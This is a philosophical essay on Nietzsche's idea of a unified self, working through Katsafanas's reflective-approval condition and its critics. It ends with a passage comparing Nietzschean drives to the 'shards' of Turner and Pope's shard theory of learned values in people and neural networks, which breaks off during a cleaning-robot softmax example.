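Katsafanas states his condition for unity in terms of single actions. A person who does something and approves of doing it is unified in doing it if learning more about the drives and affects that led her to it would not undermine her approval, and disunified if it would.

He defends the account at length in his book *The Nietzschean Self* (2016). Alfano, in *Draft review of Katsafanas's "The Nietzschean Self"*, finds him moving between a strong and a weak version of the condition:

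- On the strong version, she does A, approves of doing A, and would still approve if she learned more about what moved her.
- On the weak version, she does A, approves of doing A, and would not disapprove if she learned more about what moved her.

The weak and strong versions differ about a person who, if she knew more, would stop approving of her action without coming to disapprove of it. Only the weak version counts her as unified. That version matches Katsafanas's account of valuing, which requires only that a person not disapprove of the attraction she feels. But in his paper he calls an agent disunified if she "would not affirm" the action once she knew more, which is the strong version. The strong version also seems better as an account of unity, because a person who no longer cares whether she does something hardly agrees with herself in doing it.

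Both versions apply to actions, so the same woman may be unified when she teaches and disunified when she votes. Neither requires her to know much about herself or to reflect before she acts. An impulsive act can meet the condition, provided that she would still approve of it if she knew what caused it. An alcoholic who hates himself as he pours the drink doesn't meet it, since he never approved of the action. He is aware of his conflict, whereas the disunity that Katsafanas defines is hidden from the person who suffers from it.

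Alfano compares this kind of unity to what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a robust good. Someone who helps you only when it is convenient isn't much of a friend, even if it always happens to be convenient. Whether he is a friend depends partly on what he would do in circumstances that may never arise. In the same way, whether a person is unified depends on what she would think if she learned facts she may never learn.

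### The logic teacher

Alfano gives the example of a professor who teaches logic well and is proud of it. Without knowing it, she teaches partly out of resentment, to rebuke her father for his illogical political opinions. She is unified if and only if learning this would leave her pride intact.

Suppose a colleague points out to the teacher that every fallacy she covers in her lectures is something her father used to say at dinner. She might laugh and stay proud of the lectures, since the fallacies are real and her students learn to spot them. Or she might be ashamed of having used her students to win a family quarrel. Until the colleague speaks, a teacher who would laugh and one who would be ashamed may look no different. They could give the same lectures out of the same resentment.

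This example distinguishes the two models more clearly than the example of the alcoholic does. The teacher's resentment has a regular outlet in her work and sharpens her lectures, so a defender of the predominance model can say that her drive to teach has sublimated it. She would then be unified whether or not the truth would shame her, but for Katsafanas her unity depends on whether it would.

But the teacher who would be ashamed must differ from the one who would laugh. If disapproval always serves a rival drive, as in *Daybreak* 109, perhaps only the first teacher has a strong drive to be fair. Her disunity would then be a conflict between her resentment and that drive, and unity would again be a relation among drives. Katsafanas can resist this conclusion only if reflection contributes something that the drives do not.

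### The debt to Schiller

In *The Nietzschean Self*, Katsafanas argues that Nietzsche took his idea of unity from the poet and playwright Friedrich Schiller. Schiller admired Kant but disliked the way he set duty against inclination. He thought that someone who always had to force himself to do right would be in conflict with himself even if he never did wrong. In his essay *On Grace and Dignity* (1793), Schiller's ideal is the "beautiful soul", a person whose feelings agree so well with her duties that she does right with ease.

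Schiller's *Letters on the Aesthetic Education of Man* (1795) are even closer to Katsafanas's concerns. Schiller writes that a person can be at odds with himself in two ways. He is a savage if his feelings rule his principles, and a barbarian if his principles destroy his feelings. In both cases one part of him is firmly in charge and he is still divided, so on Schiller's view we should not expect a ruling drive to unify a person.

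However, the *Letters* also describe harmony in terms of drives. Schiller's "sense drive" ties a person to his body and the present moment, his "form drive" seeks law and permanence, and a "play drive" lets the two work together. A defender of the predominance model could therefore claim that Schiller, too, thought of unity as a relation among drives. This wouldn't settle much, because Schiller's harmony is still between reason and feeling. His form drive is more or less reason, and is nothing like a drive to fight or to have sex.

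Nietzsche's praise of Goethe's wholeness in *Twilight of the Idols* sounds very like Schiller, and Nietzsche says that Kant, "Goethe's antipode", preached the separation of reason from feeling. This may be the best passage for Katsafanas, because reason is among the things Goethe brings together. It is not conclusive, since in *The Gay Science* 333 Nietzsche reduces understanding itself to a relation among drives.

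### The vector view

Katsafanas (2014), in *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will*, explains what reflection contributes. He breaks the Kantian account of choice into three claims:

- *Suspension*: when a person reflects on her motives for an action, she suspends their influence.
- *Inclination*: motives incline her without necessitating what she does, so she could have the same motives and choose differently.
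- *Choice*: if she can do either of two things and chooses one, she will typically do it.

On his reading, Nietzsche rejects *Suspension* and keeps modest versions of the other two. Suppose a man wonders whether he has any reason to be jealous. Sarah came home late, she got off the phone quickly last night, and she has seemed withdrawn. He thinks he is weighing the evidence with detachment, and he concludes that his jealousy is justified, but he would hardly have noticed these things if he were not jealous. Othello similarly reflects a great deal about Desdemona's handkerchief, and the reflection does not help him.

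Katsafanas thinks that Nietzsche accepts a "vector model" of the will, in which deciding to do something gives a person one more motive to do it, and she acts on the balance of all her motives. For example, an alcoholic with vodka in front of him decides not to drink, holds out for a while, and then drinks. His decision had some force, but his craving was stronger. If the two had been nearly equal, the decision could have tipped the balance. If *Suspension* were true, the decision alone would settle what a person does, so a man who wanted ice cream but decided that it wasn't worth the calories wouldn't eat it. The vector model also makes sense of Nietzsche's talk of strong and weak wills, since some people's decisions carry more weight than others'.

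Reflection can also change the motives a person already has. Nietzsche claims in the *Genealogy* that people object less to suffering than to meaningless suffering. Runners seek out sensations that would alarm them if an illness produced them. A religious man who thinks sex is sinful experiences his desires as partly shameful, but some years after he loses his faith, they simply attract him. Katsafanas also imagines two people who feel the same pity for someone in distress. One thinks about her pity in a way that makes it attractive, and she helps, while the other comes to find his pity unpleasant and walks on.

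Katsafanas uses these cases against Leiter, who reads Nietzsche as holding either that conscious willing is a by-product with no effect on action, or that it only passes along what the drives have already caused. Katsafanas thinks the influence runs both ways. A person's motives affect how she reflects, her reflection alters her motives, and the altered motives affect how she reflects next. When Nietzsche denies in *Twilight* that the will moves anything, Katsafanas takes him to mean only a will with no cause outside itself, since Nietzsche praises people in the same book who can put off a decision. On this reading Nietzsche uses the word "will" carelessly, which Katsafanas thinks is more likely than that he flatly contradicts himself.

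These changes are slow, and they sometimes fail. Nietzsche had come to see pity as a danger, but he admitted in a letter of August 1880 that an hour's friendly conversation with strangers could make his whole philosophy totter. In *Daybreak* 103, he says we have to learn to think differently so that, perhaps very late, we may feel differently.

Alfano objects to the name "vector model" because, if reflection were just one vector among others, it would add to the total and leave the other motives as they were. If a woman had two motives, *m* and *n*, and her decision added a third, *d*, her action would depend on the sum *m* + *n* + *d*. But in the case of pity, reflection changes *m* itself, strengthening, weakening or redirecting it. Alfano suggests that reflection works more like a scalar, a dot product or a cross product. This isn't quite right, because a dot product is a number and has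 no direction. It would be better to say that reflection turns *m* into *R*(*m*), where *R* can stretch or rotate *m* and depends in turn on the woman's motives. Katsafanas needs both ideas, since the alcoholic's decision is an addition, while the man who lost his faith has motives that now point another way.

Riccardi's view that, for Nietzsche, a mental state has the same effects whether or not it is conscious raises a harder problem. The belief that sex is sinful might shame a man just as much if he never consciously thought about it. Katsafanas's examples show that interpretations change motives, but not that they have to be conscious to do so. Nietzsche says in *The Gay Science* 127 that the intellect usually interprets pleasure and pain without our being aware. If Riccardi is right, a person could still be unified, because her reflective judgement could still agree with her actions,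 but she couldn't become unified by consciously thinking things over.

Alfano also doubts that reflection mostly works within one person's lifetime. In most of the passages Katsafanas cites, one person's thinking changes other people's motives, often generations later. For example, priests interpret suffering as punishment, and their followers' descendants feel guilty. The logic teacher, too, probably got her standards from other people. *Daybreak* 38 contains a similar case. The older Greeks saw nothing shameful in envy, and the poet Hesiod counted it among the gifts of a good goddess. An envious potter in Hesiod's time could have learned that envy moved him and carried on happily, while an equally envious Christian potter would have been ashamed.

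On Katsafanas's account, a morality can divide people without changing their drives, just by teaching them to condemn what they find in themselves. This counts in the account's favour, since Nietzsche accuses Christianity of doing that. But a person can restore the agreement between her drives and her reflection either by changing her drives or by changing her mind about them, and Katsafanas's condition for unity gives her no reason to prefer one over the other.

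### Wagner

Wagner looks like an ideal case for deciding between the two models. Katsafanas says that Nietzsche presents Wagner as disunified even though a dominant drive controls him. The argument is that control by a dominant drive can't be enough for unity, because Wagner would then be unified, and Nietzsche calls him a decadent. Katsafanas gives the case only half a sentence in *Nietzsche's Account of Self-Conscious Agency* and refers to his book for the details.

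Creasy accepts that Wagner was disunified despite having a dominant drive. She argues that the drive dominated him in the wrong way, by repressing his sensuality. She admits that Nietzsche never clearly names the drive, but she suggests it was something like vanity. In *The Gay Science* 370, Nietzsche describes a tormented artist who wants to stamp his private suffering on everything, as if it were a law for everyone. Creasy connects this with a late note that traces an artist's vanity to self-contempt.

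Creasy finds the repressed drive in Nietzsche's remarks on Wagner's sexuality and on Wagner's last opera, *Parsifal* (1882). In a note of 1888, Nietzsche calls this sexuality the curse of Wagner's life. The hero of *Parsifal* resists a seductress and redeems a brotherhood of knights by his purity. Nietzsche thought the music expressed a longing for both sensual ecstasy and asceticism. He describes Wagner at this time as a despairing decadent who sank down before the Christian cross, and Creasy takes this to be the kind of collapse that repression makes likely. She thinks Wagner could have avoided it if his ruling drive had sublimated his sensuality and used it in his art.

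Creasy's reply successfully defends the predominance model, because on that model not every dominant drive unifies the self. Her diagnosis of Wagner is less convincing. The late note about vanity doesn't mention him, and the passage in *The Gay Science* is about Schopenhauer as well. It is also hard to believe that the composer of the love duet in *Tristan und Isolde* had given his sensuality no outlet. Nietzsche says that in *Parsifal* Wagner denied what he had earlier wanted with all his strength, and he writes in letters to his sister that Wagner degenerated in the last six years of his life. Perhaps Wagner was reasonably well unified when he wrote *Tristan* and lost that unity later.

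Katsafanas's condition could explain the case equally well. If Wagner had learned that vanity and self-contempt helped move him to write a solemn work about redemption, he might well have stopped approving of it. Since he can be considered disunified under both models, the case gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

A better test is a monk who represses his sex drive, knows that he does, and thoroughly approves. For Creasy he is disunified, because the drive is still there and has no outlet. For Katsafanas he seems to be unified, because he knows the facts and still approves. In the *Genealogy*'s third essay, Nietzsche calls the ascetic's condition a discord that *wants* to be discordant. This favours Creasy, because the ascetic's approval of his conflict doesn't remove it. Katsafanas could reply that the monk doesn't know everything. Nietzsche thinks ascetics act partly out of resentment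 against life, and a monk who learned this might be as shaken as the charitable Christian. But if the monk learned this and still approved, Katsafanas would have to call him unified, and Nietzsche probably would not.

### Approving too easily

Alfano suspects the two accounts will seldom disagree in practice. If someone's drives are disordered enough, she will almost certainly act on motives she disapproves of, or would if she knew about them. He also sees an advantage in Katsafanas's account, which explains how Nietzsche can praise people who pursue a steady course despite contrary drives.

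Alfano's suspicion is right about people who expect a good deal of themselves. A scholar who alternates between love affairs and archival work will condemn each while she is occupied with the other. But a man who follows one whim after another, and has never expected anything else of himself, may approve of every whim and still approve when he learns what caused it. He then meets Katsafanas's condition even though his drives are in disorder.

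The jealous man is a more awkward case. If someone tells him during the quarrel that he is acting out of jealousy, he may answer that of course he is jealous, since Sarah is deceiving him. Knowing the cause of his suspicion need not remove it. A month later, he looks back and is ashamed of his rage. He would have approved of it that night even if he had known its cause, but he disapproves now, so the condition has to specify when he learns the cause and in what state of mind. If *Suspension* is false, his drives affect his calm reflection too, so Katsafanas needs to give a reason for preferring it to what he thought during the quarrel.

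Alfano also imagines a man who examines his motives and approves of whatever he finds. He might discover that he gives to charity out of vanity and be delighted. Alfano raises the case against Katsafanas's account of freedom, which requires people to discover their motives, but it is also an objection to his account of unity. Katsafanas replies that people can't genuinely approve of just anything. He thinks that Nietzsche measures values by the will to power, and that willing always seeks some resistance to overcome. If the man's actions neither seek resistance nor overcome it, he can't genuinely approve of them, however much they please him.

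This excludes a lazy man but not a vain philanthropist who enjoys a struggle. It also changes the account. Unity was supposed to be agreement between a person's actions and her own judgement, but now her judgement also has to meet a standard she may never have accepted. Katsafanas would say the standard isn't foreign to her, since she seeks resistance whenever she wills anything, but that is a large claim for the account to depend on. It may be simpler to admit that the blithe man is unified. Nietzsche could despise him for other reasons, as he despises the last man.

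### How anyone could tell

Mollison argues that even if Katsafanas's condition for unity is right, nobody could find out by introspection whether she meets it. She would have to know what she would think if she knew more about her drives, and introspection can't supply that further knowledge. Introspection is also likely to make her overestimate her unity. She may mistake a coherent story about her life for coherence among her drives, or identify with her dominant drive and assume that the rest of her is equally united. Even a great person who relied on introspection would be right that she is unified but lack good evidence for it.

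Mollison adds that the habit of looking inward is itself a bad sign. In *Ecce Homo*, Nietzsche calls "know thyself" a recipe for decline, and says that becoming what you are presupposes not having the slightest idea what you are. People absorbed in a great task forget themselves. Mollison allows that Katsafanas does better here than some rivals, because his condition doesn't require a person to introspect, only that she would approve if she did.

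Mollison thinks achievements are better evidence. Nietzsche never met Caesar, Shakespeare or Goethe, and he judged them by what they did and wrote. To assess himself in *Ecce Homo*, he went through his books one by one.

Achievements alone can't show that a person is unified. If they could, Wagner would be one of the most unified people who ever lived, since he spent a quarter of a century on the four operas of the *Ring* and had a theatre built to stage them. Creasy quotes a late note in which Nietzsche complains that people have always confused the exhausted with the fullest, because exhausted people can seem enormously energetic. Mollison concedes that truly great deeds are hard to identify, even for the person who performs them. Nietzsche thought *Parsifal* revealed Wagner's exhaustion, but many listeners think it is his greatest work.

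Katsafanas's condition allows a more direct test, because other people can tell a person what she can't find out by looking inward. A colleague can tell the logic teacher where her examples come from. Her first answer is weak evidence, since she may sincerely but mistakenly say that she is as proud as ever. Her approval has probably survived if, a year later, she still teaches the course with the same care and can joke about her father in class, but probably not if she has found a reason to give the course to someone else.

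## Whether agency requires unity, and what produces it

Creasy thinks that for Nietzsche only a unified person can act. Wagner composed the *Ring* and Socrates profoundly influenced Athens, but on her reading Nietzsche does not count either man as a genuine agent, because neither was unified.

### From unity to agency

Her argument has three premises:

1. What a person does is her own action only if it comes from her as a whole.
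2. She is nothing over and above her drives, so it comes from her as a whole only if her drives form a whole.
3. Disordered drives do not form a whole.

It follows that a person with disordered drives behaves in various ways but does not act.

The idea that an action has to come from the whole person is plausible in some cases. A man who kicks his wife in his sleep hasn't attacked her, though something in him moved his leg. In *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche describes decadents in similar terms, as people who can't help reacting to a stimulus and who follow every impulse. Creasy extends this to people who look far more disciplined. She argues that if one drive represses the others, part of the person always opposes what he does, so the action can't come from his whole being.

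Creasy suggests that Socrates' overgrown rational instinct "acts upon and through him" when he walks in the countryside, questions people and drinks the hemlock. She cites Nietzsche's remark that Socrates had no choice about being rational. But in *Ecce Homo* Nietzsche also writes "I never had any choice" about his own inspiration for *Zarathustra*, and he compares the experience to a storm of feelings of freedom. Having no choice therefore can't be what keeps Socrates from being an agent, so Creasy has to rely on the drives he repressed.

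Even then, the argument demands too much of action in the ordinary sense. Suppose an alcoholic has refused every drink for ten years and still wants one. His craving has no outlet, so his refusal doesn't come from the whole of him. Yet refusing a drink seems as clear a case as any of a man doing something himself instead of letting an impulse carry him along. Nietzsche might answer that having to fight one's instincts is a sign of decadence. That may be a reason to pity the man, but it doesn't show that he fails to act.

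### Action as an achievement

Creasy uses "action" for an achievement that most people never manage, so she isn't denying that Socrates and Wagner did things. On her reading, people's drives constantly express themselves in what they do, but only a few people are the real source of what they do. Being that source requires unity. She leaves open whether unity is also sufficient for this, but she denies that it is sufficient for *free* agency.

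The drawback of this reply is that it implies hardly anyone acts. Nietzsche says that in modern times "everyone is sick to some extent", and Creasy takes him to think that decadence has been typical since people first formed societies. She accepts this consequence and says Nietzsche's standard for agency is extremely demanding.

We would still need the ordinary distinction between a decadent who falls down the stairs and one who runs down them. Both merely behave in Creasy's sense, but only the second does so on purpose. Her sense of "action" can therefore only supplement the ordinary one. The argument also risks becoming empty, because if "action" just means what unified people do, disunified people fail to act by definition.

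Creasy can avoid this if unity gives people an ability that we can recognize independently, such as the ability to resist a stimulus. But Socrates had that ability. In Plato's *Symposium*, the handsome Alcibiades describes how he tried to seduce Socrates and failed. Creasy would say that Socrates resisted only because a tyrannical drive compelled him, and that such control tends to break down eventually. Perhaps it does, but a later breakdown would not show that Socrates lacked self-control before it.

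### Agency in degrees

Agency seems to come in degrees. An action is more a person's own the more of her drives it expresses and the fewer it requires her to suppress. When a scholar writes a book on a subject she loves, for friends whose opinion she values, the action is very much her own. When she writes a dull review because she is afraid of an editor, the action is less her own, but it is still something she does.

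Nietzsche gives this reading some support. He says that everyone is sick "to some extent", and he speaks of strong and weak wills where others speak of free and unfree ones. Christopher Janaway, whom Sahaj and Vandenabeele quote, calls the achievement of self-knowledge "a matter of degree", and one could say the same about achieving unity. If agency depends on unity, it should also come in degrees unless there is a threshold. Creasy sets one by counting a person as active only if no conflicting drive remains. But it seems arbitrary to deny all agency to someone with one small conflict, as if their drives were in chaos.

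The reading also helps with a difficulty Creasy mentions in a note, which is that much depends on how we divide up a person's actions. Socrates's sex drive may not have opposed a walk in the countryside, even if it opposed a life devoted to disinterested truth. We can say that the walk was more his own than the life was, without deciding whether he was an agent.

The reading has a weakness too, because nobody can count a person's drives or measure how strong they are. We can often compare two things that one person did, as with the book and the review, but it would be hard to say whether Wagner was more of an agent than Socrates. Still, this is a less serious problem than having to deny that either of them acted.

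### A self, an agent and a great person

Some of the trouble comes from merging three standards, of which being a self is the least demanding. *Beyond Good and Evil* 12 describes the soul as a society of drives, and everyone has such a society, however badly it runs. When Nietzsche asks in *Human, All Too Human*, "How could the ego act without the ego?", he is arguing that nobody has ever acted without a personal motive, and this applies to a decadent as much as to Goethe.

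But Nietzsche doesn't keep to this use. In *Daybreak* 105 he writes that most people never do anything for their ego. They act for a "phantom" of it, which has formed in the heads of the people around them. Most people lack an "ego" in this sense because their opinions and values come from others. Having one is closer to being an agent, whose drives are ordered enough for her actions to be her own.

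Greatness requires more than agency or unity. A woman whose only drive is to collect stamps could be an agent, but nobody would call her great. Creasy writes that Nietzsche associates greatness with an especially "rich and complex" unity. *Nietzsche and Amor Fati* (2009) notes that Nietzsche also calls the love of fate (*amor fati*) his "formula for greatness in a human being". A well-ordered person might still lack this love and wish that her life had gone differently.

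Greatness may even hinder agency. In *Feeling, Not Freedom*, Miyasaki (2016) finds two conflicting ideals in Nietzsche. One is animal health, a strong hierarchy of drives that makes for a strong will and efficient action. The other is the person who is as multiple as he is whole, whose diverse drives resist one another. Miyasaki points out that such a person looks surprisingly like a decadent and is likely to be weaker in some respects than someone simpler. Goethe worked on *Faust* for some sixty years, and a playwright who cared only about plays would probably have finished it sooner. Nietzsche's admiration for Goethe is therefore poor evidence about what an ordinary person needs to act.

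### Who puts the drives in order

Whichever standard of unity we choose, we can ask how anyone comes to meet it. Suppose a scholar is torn between her drives at twenty and unified at forty. If she put them in order herself, she must already have been able at twenty to form a plan and carry it out against resistance. That seems to require a unified agent, which is what the plan was supposed to produce. If the drives fell into order on their own, she seems merely to have been lucky.

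Nietzsche writes both as if a person orders her own drives and as if that order develops without her direction. He says in *Twilight of the Idols* that Goethe "created himself", and in *Beyond Good and Evil* 284 he recommends sitting on one's affects as on horses, which seems to require a self separate from the affects. But in *Ecce Homo* he describes an organizing idea that grows unconsciously in a person and prepares her abilities before she knows her task. He once wrote that Wagner's ruling passion became aware of itself and took charge of his nature.

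R. Lanier Anderson argues that Goethe's unity counts as his own because he generated it. This makes it especially hard to explain what produces unity, because the Goethe who generated it may already have been unified, and then we have to ask who unified him. We can avoid this problem by not requiring agents to generate their own unity. Someone who learned French as a baby can speak it without having chosen to learn it. Likewise, whether the scholar is an agent at forty can depend on how her drives are ordered at that age, not on how they came to be ordered that way.

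The problem is also easier if unity comes in degrees, because a person who is only partly unified can then become more so. At twenty, the scholar may have just enough order among her drives to refuse invitations for a month. If she finds she likes the work, she may manage two months the next time.

A person doesn't choose the drives she starts with, so luck still plays a part. Nietzsche credits his recovery from his own periods of decadence to his "instinctive certainty", and Creasy wonders whether such recovery is just a matter of having a resilient temperament. Nobody chooses her temperament either. A person can still do some of the later work of ordering her drives, though her initial luck affects how well she does it.

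### The lack of fit

Sebastian Gardner describes a related problem, a "lack of fit" between Nietzsche's theory of the self and his practical ideals. Nietzsche treats the "I" as a fiction, or as nothing more than power relations among drives, yet he admires the "sovereign individual" of the *Genealogy*'s second essay, who sets his own values and has earned the right to make promises. It is hard to see how this man could set his own values if he believed that his "I" was a fiction.

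Gardner's solution, which Sahaj and Vandenabeele call the transcendental reading, is Kantian. He argues that drives may cause what a person wants but can't replace the "I" who wants it. This "I" isn't a substance and has no power to escape causation. Leiter (2010), summarizing Gardner's paper, reports that Gardner thinks Nietzsche left the conflict in place deliberately, to show that a philosopher can't understand the self entirely as a part of nature or entirely from the standpoint of the person who thinks and acts.

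Janaway adds that a person can control her affects only if she is distinct from the affects she has. He also distinguishes the unity of anyone who can say "I" from the unity of the sovereign individual, which only a few achieve.

Sahaj and Vandenabeele keep the "I" but deny that it is the source of agency. They give the example of Julie, who thinks of herself as generous and helps a friend. When she later needs help, he doesn't give it. She angrily reminds him of what she did for him, then wonders whether she was generous after all. Saying "I" throughout didn't make her actions agree with her idea of herself.

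They also ask how the "I" could arise from the drives and yet be impossible to explain in terms of them. They propose that the "I" and the drives are one thing seen from two perspectives. Similarly, a chair is both something to sit on and a great many atoms. The chair isn't a further object alongside the atoms, even though no single atom is a chair.

If they are right, "she put her drives in order" and "her drives came into order" can describe the same event, just as "she raised her arm" and "her muscles contracted" can. We then don't have to choose between the agent and the drives as the source of the order. But giving two descriptions of the event doesn't explain why it happened to her and not to somebody else, so the proposal doesn't remove the luck in whose drives come into order.

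### Fate

In *The Paradox of Fatalism and Self-Creation in Nietzsche*, Leiter (1998) treats self-creation as a problem for Nietzsche, who also thinks that people are fated to be what they are. *Nietzsche's Fatalism* (2022), an interview with Leiter on the Blog of the APA, explains this fatalism by comparing a person to a plant. Cultivation and weather affect how a tomato plant grows, but it will never produce apples. Natural facts about a person similarly limit the course her life can take. Leiter says that in self-creation "there is no self that chooses to create the self anew", and he compares it to the self-mastery of *Daybreak* 109, where one drive fights another.

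On Leiter's fatalist reading, unity is a matter of luck, but some people can still have it. *Nietzsche, Nature, Nurture* goes further and denies that there is any paradox, because being fated is part of what enables us to create ourselves. This is partly right, since a person with no settled nature would have nothing to work on, just as a gardener who knew nothing fixed about her plants couldn't cultivate them. But the argument shows only that people can cultivate the character they already have, not that they could have chosen a different one.

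Miyasaki agrees with Leiter that Nietzsche leaves no room for free will, but doubts that a person's own nature is the main cause of her life. In *Twilight*, Nietzsche says that nobody can disentangle the fatality of a person's nature from the fatality of everything that has been and will be. On Miyasaki's reading, only the whole course of the world determines anything. This reading fits the passage better than Leiter's, but it makes the comparison with a plant less useful for explaining why one person turns out differently from another.

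### The feeling of freedom

Miyasaki thinks Nietzsche cares about how free people feel, not how free they are. His best evidence is the sovereign individual, whom society produces by training people, through praise and punishment, to be regular and calculable. Miyasaki argues that this training doesn't produce someone with a special power to choose, which would be an odd result. The sovereign individual can make promises because his desires are so regular that he can predict what he will do, and he doesn't promise what he won't do. Nietzsche puts "free" in quotation marks here and describes the man's proud *consciousness* of his freedom, so Nietzsche may not agree that the man is free.

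Miyasaki reads self-creation in the same way. In *The Gay Science* 290, a person who gives style to her character conceals or reinterprets what she can't remove, and Miyasaki concludes that she changes mainly how her character looks to her. He similarly argues that Goethe only "aspired to" totality, and fought the separation of reason from feeling to the degree that he had failed to unite them. This reading of Goethe is unconvincing, because he may also have overcome the separation he fought, and Nietzsche says in the same passage that Goethe disciplined himself to wholeness.

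According to Miyasaki, people feel free when they meet resistance. Nietzsche writes that we should look for the highest type of free man "five steps from tyranny", where he must constantly overcome the greatest resistance. Higher people therefore seek equal opponents, and since they may well lose, they are often less free in practice than people who avoid risk.

But Miyasaki can't distinguish the higher person by the feeling of freedom alone. The fanatic also enjoys the feeling of willing and may feel as free as Goethe did, yet Nietzsche despises him. Miyasaki can reply that the fanatic doesn't love fate, but that adds a criterion beyond the feeling of freedom.

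Miyasaki also concedes, in a note, that the sovereign individual can predict himself because his character is "strongly hierarchical in its priorities and ends", while weaker people are too erratic to do so. Gemes would say that this difference in how people's drives are ordered makes the sovereign individual more of an agent, while Miyasaki would say that it only makes him more predictable. Their dispute is partly about whether such an order counts as freedom, and one can accept that the order matters without settling that question.

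### Fichte on conscience and society

The example of the sovereign individual also suggests that other people may put a person's drives in order. Johann Gottlieb Fichte (1762–1814), a follower of Kant, had thought so too. Nietzsche rarely mentioned Fichte except to insult him, but the two have a surprising amount in common. Fichte denied that any substance lies behind the "I", which he said is only an activity, and he described a person as a system of drives that need to come into harmony.

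Fichte held that a *natural drive* seeks enjoyment, and that a *pure drive* toward independence lets us step back and ask whether to follow it. Since the pure drive only holds us back, he added an *ethical drive* that joins the two and moves us to do what we judge in good conscience, after honest reflection, to be our duty. We learn this kind of reflection from other free people, who call on us to act freely. In his lectures on the scholar's vocation (1794), Fichte concluded that anyone who lives among slaves undermines his own freedom, so people can become whole only in a society of equals.

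Nietzsche's sovereign individual calls his dominant instinct his conscience. This instinct developed over many generations of custom and cruel punishment. In *Beyond Good and Evil* Nietzsche claims that only aristocratic societies have ever improved human beings, and that such societies need slavery "in some sense".

If society does the ordering, a person doesn't have to be unified already to become unified. Fichte doesn't take full advantage of this, because he puts a free "I" at the foundation of all experience and says that we can only intuit it, never prove it. Nietzsche needs no such "I", but he also says in the *Genealogy* that life in society turned people's cruelty inward and divided them against themselves. He therefore needs to explain why the same training produces a sovereign individual in a few cases and a bad conscience in most. He also gives no good evidence that a slave-owning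 aristocracy does this ordering better than Fichte's society of equals would.

### Wholeness in the world

All these accounts assume that wholeness is an arrangement inside a person. Zamosc challenges this in *Nietzschean Wholeness*, pointing out that *The Gay Science* 290 never mentions wholeness. It says only that a person should be satisfied with herself, and she might be satisfied with a divided self if she took it as a spur to future efforts. Nietzsche writes about wholeness much more often in the *Untimely Meditations* (1873–1876), where his subject is culture.

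On Zamosc's reading of these early essays, a person is whole when her outward actions match her inner freedom. They match only when she works for a culture that helps everyone become free. Nietzsche's example in the last essay is Wagner, who fought to reunite language and music because their separation had confused people's feelings. Wagner made himself whole by trying to unify something outside himself. Such a struggle might produce inner harmony, but wholeness doesn't consist in that harmony.

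If wholeness is the expression of a person's freedom in what she does, she must already be free to become whole, so her agency can't depend on her wholeness. This account of wholeness would also explain how Nietzsche could present Wagner as a model of wholeness in 1876 and as a decadent in 1888. He may have changed his mind about what wholeness is as well as about Wagner.

Zamosc thinks that Nietzsche's idea of wholeness stayed the same, and he notes that in *Ecce Homo* Nietzsche still thought highly of the last two essays of the *Untimely Meditations*. But he allows that someone could accept his reading of the early works and reject it for the later ones. The passage on Goethe is a good reason to do so, because Goethe fights the separation of reason, sensibility, feeling and will, which are all parts of one man.

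## How a network's heuristics might or might not become one goal

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, an account of how people come to value things. Like Nietzsche, they start from many separate influences on what a person does, but the theory draws on neuroscience and machine learning, not on his work. They hoped it would also help explain trained networks, since a baby's brain and an untrained network both start with largely random connections and learn partly from reward.

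### How a child comes to value juice

Turner and Pope's main example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. They assume that most connections in her cortex are random at first, that her brain constantly learns to predict what will happen next, and that her genes supply a few simple reward circuits. One of these responds to the taste of sugar when she is hungry.

The baby happens to grab a juice pouch within reach and takes a sip. The reward strengthens whatever in her brain has just led to this, so she becomes more likely to reach for a pouch she sees in front of her. At this stage she has only a reflex, and she can't look for juice behind her because she doesn't know what is there. As she learns to predict her surroundings, she forms a picture of the room. One day she turns round to a pouch she knew was there, and the reward strengthens the turning as well. Later she learns to plan, and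 reward likewise makes her favour plans she expects to end in juice.

Turner and Pope call this collection of influences her juice shard. A shard is the set of computations that similar rewards have strengthened, and it is most active in situations like those where the rewards came. They think this explains why people will ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but won't give the price of the shoes to save a distant one. Most of the rewards that taught people to care about children came face to face.

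When Turner and Pope write that shards "bid" for plans, they mean only that an active shard makes some plans more likely. All the shards rely on the same picture of the world, and Turner has said that he didn't want readers to imagine a crowd of homunculi.

The baby ends up wanting juice rather than reward. Her brain had been using its idea of a juice pouch when the sugar circuit fired, so the reward strengthened the connection between that idea and her actions. If someone offered, once she was grown up, to put a wire in her brain that set off the sugar circuit directly, her juice shard would count against the plan, because she would expect to drink less juice afterwards. Katsafanas draws the same kind of distinction between the aim of the sex drive and its function, which is reproduction.

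### Shards and drives

Richardson describes drives as dispositions that exist because selection favoured a certain result, and shards are most like drives in this sense. A person has many drives and many shards, which can conflict and need not be conscious. Both also grow or shrink with experience. In *Daybreak* 119, the day's events feed some drives and starve others. Expressing a drive is enough to feed it, but a shard grows when reward follows its activity and may not grow otherwise.

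A larger difference between drives and shards is that a drive does not need a trigger. Katsafanas writes that drives "actively seek opportunities for expression" and sometimes distort what a person perceives to get them. The aggressive man at the supermarket, for example, saw a snub where there was none. An aggressive shard would stay inactive until he met something like the situations that had strengthened it.

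Rats short of salt behave more as if they had a drive. They become attracted to signals they learned to associate with extremely salty water, even though they found the water unpleasant at the time. Shard theory in its simplest form doesn't predict this, because a bodily need has changed what attracts the rats before any reward could have done so.

The contrast is weaker in an agent that plans. Turner and Pope discuss people who avoid the sweets aisle because they know they will be tempted there. On their account, shards that influence planning keep a person out of situations that would fully activate her sweets shard. A shard can also lead a person into situations that activate it. Turner expects a child's liking for bananas to get her more bananas, which brings more reward and strengthens the liking. Still, something has to activate the shard while she is planning.

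A network also need not have affects. Swann's love made Odette look beautiful to him, whereas a shard in a network may only raise the score of some plans and lower the score of others. If affects matter only because they change what a person notices and pursues, changing the scores could have the same effect without any feeling. But Katsafanas holds that valuing something requires an affective orientation toward it, so by his definition a network without affects would value nothing, however reliably it pursued its goals.

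### Whether the strongest heuristic takes over

If using a heuristic strengthens it, we might expect the strongest one to crowd out the rest. Suppose a network that controls a cleaning robot has learned three heuristics: sweep up crumbs, put away toys and mop up spills. In a messy kitchen all three apply, but the robot can do only one thing at a time. Sweeping has a score of 2, and the others each have a score of 1.

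A common way to turn scores into choices is to raise the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide each result by the total. The powers here are 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 12.83. The robot therefore sweeps 58% of the time and does each of the other jobs 21% of the time.

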